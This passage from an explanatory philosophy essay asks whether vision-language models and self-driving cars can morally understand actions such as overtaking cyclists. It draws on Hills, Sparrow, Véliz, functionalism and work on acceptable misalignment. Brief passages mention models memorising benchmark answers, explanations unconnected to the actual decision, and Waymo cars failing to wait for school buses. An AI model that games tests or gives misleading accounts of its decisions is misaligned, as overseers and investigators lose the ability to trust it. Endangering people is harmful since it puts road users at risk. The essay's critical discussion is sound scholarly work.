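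One control is to test a model without the video. If it does equally well, it is relying on the wording of the question. *MM-SCALE* (2026), which uses still images and a five-point scale of moral acceptability, records whether people based each judgement on the picture, the text or both. A driving test could go further and ask annotators to mark the detail that decided their judgement, such as the gap beside a cyclist. A model that answers "unfair" because of the cyclist's bright jacket would then get no credit.

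The human baseline would come from people who hadn't helped to set the answers. If one cyclist agrees with a panel of other annotators 80% of the time about what is unfair, a model that scores 80% has reached human level, and a score of 95% would be a reason to check for leaked answers. The panel should include people who cycle and people who don't, with a separate score for each group.

Finally, the test would need a lot of footage. If one pass in 25 is unfair, 1,000 randomly chosen passes would contain only about 40 unfair ones. Researchers could search for likely examples, as Sun and colleagues did by picking clips that scored badly on the rules. But that method would miss unfair passes that break no rule.

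## Whether judging correctly amounts to understanding

Suppose a vision-language model passed such a test by labeling every clip as a good judge would, even clips unlike anything in its training data, and never changed its answer when the question was reworded. Its moral performance would be perfect, and it would probably have moral competence too. Some philosophers would still deny that it understands why squeezing past a cyclist is wrong.

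### Understanding as a set of abilities

Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, distinguishes moral understanding from moral knowledge. If a driving instructor tells her pupil that it would be wrong to overtake a cyclist on a bend, he knows it would be wrong. But if he can't say why, he doesn't understand it, and he may not realise that overtaking just before the brow of a hill is wrong too. Hills objects to simply deferring to other people's moral opinions because she thinks understanding is vital to being virtuous and deference doesn't provide it, as Routley (2024) explains in *Are the problems of moral and aesthetic testimony a unified problem*.

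Hills describes understanding as a set of abilities. In this example, the pupil has to grasp that overtaking is wrong because the driver can't see whether anything is coming. Each ability could be tested in a machine as well as in the pupil.

| Ability | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Give an explanation with a faulty step and see if he objects |
| Explain it in his own words | Ask him to explain it to a child |
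| Get from the reason to the verdict | Tell him the view is blocked and ask whether to overtake |
| Do this in a similar case | Replace the bend with the brow of a hill |
| Get from the verdict to the reason | Say that overtaking is wrong and ask why |
| Do this in a similar case | Say that passing a horse at speed is wrong and ask why |

An examiner also has to check that the abilities work together. If a system's stated reason for judging overtaking wrong is the bend, its verdict should change when the examiner straightens the road. No finite set of tests can show that the system will handle every similar case, but the same is true of driving tests for people.

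Explaining used to be the most impressive of these abilities in a machine. Freire and colleagues recall that René Descartes thought the only reliable outward sign of thought was using words appropriately in endlessly varied circumstances, which he believed no machine could do. Language models now come close enough to doing this that it is a poor test of thought. Freire and colleagues compare the impression of a mind behind a model's words to seeing a face in a cloud. They argue that this impression can be much stronger than the evidence for it, though they don't claim it is always mistaken.

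Libert and colleagues require less than Hills does. They check that a system's verdicts stay the same when a case is reworded, don't switch back and forth as the stakes rise, and don't look random. They also check that the system never picks an option when everyone involved prefers another that is allowed. They call these conditions a floor, and it is a low one. A car that always squeezed past cyclists would meet the first three conditions, and would fail the fourth only when everyone involved, including the impatient man behind, wanted it to wait.

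A rival account holds that moral understanding is just the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list is too narrow because it leaves out what people learn from their own experience. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* objects that accounts like hers are too intellectual to explain why people with moral understanding can rely on themselves. If either objection is right, a machine could pass all six tests and still lack part of moral understanding.

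### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. Their objection was that even if such weapons could one day make moral decisions as well as soldiers do, they still couldn't act for the right reasons.

Purves and his co-authors' main example is a sociopath who joins the army to defend his country from invasion. He attacks only legitimate targets and uses no more force than he should, but he does this because he likes following orders, and he doesn't care about the suffering he causes. They think anyone who is uneasy about sending him to war should be just as uneasy about autonomous weapons. Dombrovszki (2021) quotes the example at length in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

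The argument's first premise is that people who make life-and-death decisions must make them for the right reasons. The second, which matters more for understanding, is that a machine can't treat anything as a reason. Purves and his co-authors consider two accounts of what treating a fact as a reason involves. A person might need something like a belief that the fact counts in favour of an action, or the fact might need to strike her as important when she thinks about the action. They think AI systems can do neither.

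The soldier example doesn't establish this premise, because he may understand perfectly well. Purves and his co-authors mention that some researchers think psychopaths recognise moral facts but aren't moved by them. A soldier like that could pass all of Hills's tests. He lacks concern for the people he hurts, which is a serious fault but not a lack of understanding.

The premise also causes problems when applied to people. A driver who has given cyclists plenty of room for 30 years probably does it as automatically as she changes gear. She may be able to explain the habit if asked, but another driver might only be able to say that his father taught him. If acting for the right reasons requires thinking of the cyclist's safety each time, a lot of good driving fails the test. A machine might pass if the habit only has to respond to the right features and adjust when they change.

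The first driver's habit may have grown out of concern for cyclists, either her own or her father's, but the car's behaviour may also have grown out of its engineers' concern for them. The driver still has an advantage if she can recall the reason for her habit and change the habit when that reason no longer applies. An examiner can test a machine for this ability.

In *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill*, Young (2022) thinks it is morally preferable to send a machine than real soldiers, because a machine that can't act for reasons can't act for bad ones. Soldiers will probably act for the right reasons, but they might not. He would favour human troops because of their reasons only if they were ideal soldiers, and even then the lives that machines might save could count against sending them. The same argument applies to driving. Some drivers pass close to cyclists to punish them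 for being on the road. A self-driving car has no such motive, although its makers can have bad motives.

Purves and his co-authors gave two reasons for treating driverless cars more leniently than weapons. Cars have a peaceful purpose, and they rarely make lethal decisions. Dombrovszki considers this a double standard. He argues that enemy soldiers are legitimate targets in a just war, so a fair comparison would count only accidental killings of other people, which would make the difference between weapons and cars much smaller. Purves and his co-authors were not very worried about this kind of objection. They accepted that their argument might also rule out driverless cars, and thought that a large enough moral advantage could outweigh it.

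### Having something at stake

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, imagines a man called Adam whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die, and his father's organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Adam consults an app that gives the same advice as a panel of ethics experts would. He follows the advice and sleeps well that night.

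Sparrow finds Adam's thinking shallow. He compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to calculate his mortgage, and Charles, who takes a mechanic's advice about a strange noise in his engine. Nobody would call them shallow, because anyone with the right skills could solve their problems for them. Sparrow thinks a moral problem belongs to the person who faces it, so Adam can't hand over his decision. If he comes to regret it, he will regret his own action, and having followed the best advice available won't comfort him.

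Sparrow's argument depends on the claim that moral problems are personal. But Adam would be equally shallow if he had unthinkingly obeyed an answer from a panel of human experts. The example shows a fault in Adam that would remain even if the app understood everything.

Some philosophers see nothing wrong with taking moral advice in this way. Sreenivasan (2023) finds no good objection, in the basic case, to accepting advice from someone who knows the right thing to do when you don't. Sliwa (2012) argues that relying on what others tell us about morality is no different from relying on them about anything else. Sparrow agrees that people should sometimes ask for advice, but thinks good advice mostly supplies facts or a new way of seeing the problem.

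He also claims that the force of a moral statement depends partly on the speaker's life. For example, someone who has had to decide about a dying parent can give Adam advice that would be "mere words" from anyone else. This is a plausible account of what moves people. A driver may well take "that was terrifying" more seriously from a cyclist than from a dashboard. But if the driver's pass was terrifying, the statement is just as true when the dashboard displays it. The machine's lack of a life affects how people respond to its labels much more than whether the labels are right.

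Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, thinks moral understanding itself requires feeling. In philosophy, zombies are imaginary creatures that behave exactly like people but have no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and protect the vulnerable without ever feeling empathy or guilt. Véliz argues that it wouldn't be a moral agent, and that algorithms resemble it in some of their tasks. She therefore thinks nothing could be an explicit ethical agent without being a full one, and merges these two of Moor's categories.

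In one example, Véliz describes a robot that sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. She says that the person's struggle isn't a reason for the robot, which is only carrying out an instruction. The robot has no desires and no idea what it is like for your arms to hurt.

Véliz's key premise is that nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt it. The premise is too strong if "pain" means only physical pain. A few people are born unable to feel it, and it would be strange to say they can't understand why running someone over is wrong. Véliz could reply that they have felt fear and grief, and can work out the rest from there. The broader claim that understanding harm requires some kind of feeling is much harder to test, since everyone who has ever understood a harm has had feelings.

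Véliz also argues that you can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. That is less convincing now that researchers have moved GPT-4.1's driving decisions closer to experts' by adding moral reasons to the prompt. If she replies that the reasons were just more input, then responding to reasons no longer separates people from machines, and her argument depends entirely on what she says about feeling.

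### The functionalist reply

*Functionalists* define a mental state by what causes it and how it affects behaviour and other mental states. A functionalist about understanding would say that a system understands if it has all the abilities Hills lists, because understanding is nothing more than having them. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, whom Véliz names as her opponents, take a similar view of moral agency and write of a "mind-less morality".

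A moral zombie would, by definition, pass every test that a person can pass. Véliz and a functionalist could therefore agree about every label and explanation it would give but still disagree about whether it understands, and more clips wouldn't settle the question.

This doesn't commit functionalists to saying that every system that performs well understands. A system that had memorised the answers to a test couldn't judge a new case, and one whose explanations were unconnected to its verdicts would lack part of what Hills describes. Many objections to current language models are of this kind, and functionalists can accept all of them.

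The functionalist reply is weaker as an account of virtue. If a zombie stops to help a cyclist who has fallen, it does the right thing, but it seems odd to call it kind. A functionalist can accept that kindness requires feeling while denying that understanding does. This distinction seems reasonable, since a person can understand exactly why someone needs help and not care.

### Being responsible

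If understanding an action requires being able to answer for it, no car understands what it does to a cyclist. A driver who frightens a cyclist can apologise, feel ashamed or lose his licence, but nobody can punish a car in a way that matters to it.

Moral understanding doesn't seem to require being responsible for what one does. Someone forced at gunpoint to drive at a cyclist may understand exactly how wrong it is, yet few people would blame him. Véliz argues that algorithms can't be responsible because they lack moral understanding. Someone who accepts her argument can't also use algorithms' lack of responsibility as separate evidence that they lack understanding.

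Responsibility is still a practical problem. Sparrow argued in 2007 that when an autonomous weapon does what would otherwise be a war crime, there may be nobody to blame. In Dombrovszki's example, such a weapon destroys a village. The programmers may not be able to predict what a learning system will do, and some may have written their code for a different product. The commander may know even less about how the weapon works. For cars, the main candidates for blame are the manufacturer and the owner. Dombrovszki observes that philosophers tend to treat uncertainty about blame as a problem to solve for cars but as grounds for banning autonomous weapons.

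The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots would have to respond appropriately to blame, since they are certain to make mistakes. A car could perhaps do this too, by keeping further back after a cyclist shouts at it. But a cyclist who shouts at a driver usually wants the driver to be sorry as well as to drive better next time, and changing the car's behaviour doesn't make it sorry.

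### What a car needs and what an adviser needs

The cyclist on the bend mainly needs the car to stay back, and to do so because of features that will also make it stay back on other roads. The car can do this without caring about him. The argument about right reasons is also weakest here, because it concerns decisions about who lives and dies, and most passes don't involve one.

Suppose a driver asks a language model whether she was wrong to overtake. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* discusses the philosopher Nickel's proposed requirement that people act from an understanding of moral claims. A sound explanation could help her do that, but a bare verdict wouldn't, whether or not the model itself understood the matter. A book can help in the same way without understanding anything. But if she asks the model about everything and stops thinking for herself, her judgement may get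 worse. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) lists damage to a person's moral character as a possible reason not to trust moral testimony.

Self-driving cars and machines that give advice also need different kinds of explanation. If a car hits a cyclist, investigators need to know why it pulled out, and a good argument that played no part in the decision will mislead them. A driver who wants advice can judge an argument on its merits, however the machine arrived at it.

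Blame requires someone who can answer for what happened. When Waymo's cars failed to wait for school buses, the company had to deal with the citations and the recall, which it could do whether or not the cars understood anything.

### Whether a moral machine would share human values

Some researchers hope that a machine with its own moral understanding would be safer, because it could work out what to do in situations its designers never considered. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that any machine that is both generally intelligent and good will need to make its own moral judgements.

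van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, doubt that this is a workable way to keep autonomous robots in line with human values. They define a moral agent as one that can tell right from wrong and chooses to act accordingly. The hope is that an artificial moral agent would share people's values and not merely behave as if it did. But building one might require something like consciousness, which nobody knows how to create, and people may not want to create it. Even if someone succeeded, van Lier and colleagues argue, there would be no guarantee that its values would match ours.

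Moral agency doesn't guarantee shared values. The man flashing his headlights is a full ethical agent, but he and the cyclist want very different things. On Hills's account, a machine that understood why overtaking on the bend is wrong would have to agree that it is wrong, but it might not care, like the sociopathic soldier.

However, van Lier and colleagues don't demand a guarantee from their own proposal. They argue that no system can be fully aligned with human values, so developers should aim for acceptable misalignment. They compare this to building a playground, where children will still fall but the builders can keep the climbing frames low and put soft ground under them. The remaining risk is acceptable if it is limited, if the builders can justify it publicly, and if people can reassess it later. An artificial moral agent whose values mostly matched ours might meet these conditions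 too. The technical difficulty of building one is a better reason not to rely on it.

One proposed alternative is to make machines easier to anticipate, using animals as a model. Horses don't share human values, but people can live and work with them because they know roughly what horses can and can't do. Similarly, a cyclist doesn't need to know a car's values if he knows that it will stay behind him on a bend and how much room it will leave when it passes.

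But predictability isn't enough for van Lier and colleagues. They also want to know who bears the remaining risk and whether those people had any power to accept or refuse it. This fits Lin's point that fewer deaths overall might not excuse killing more cyclists.
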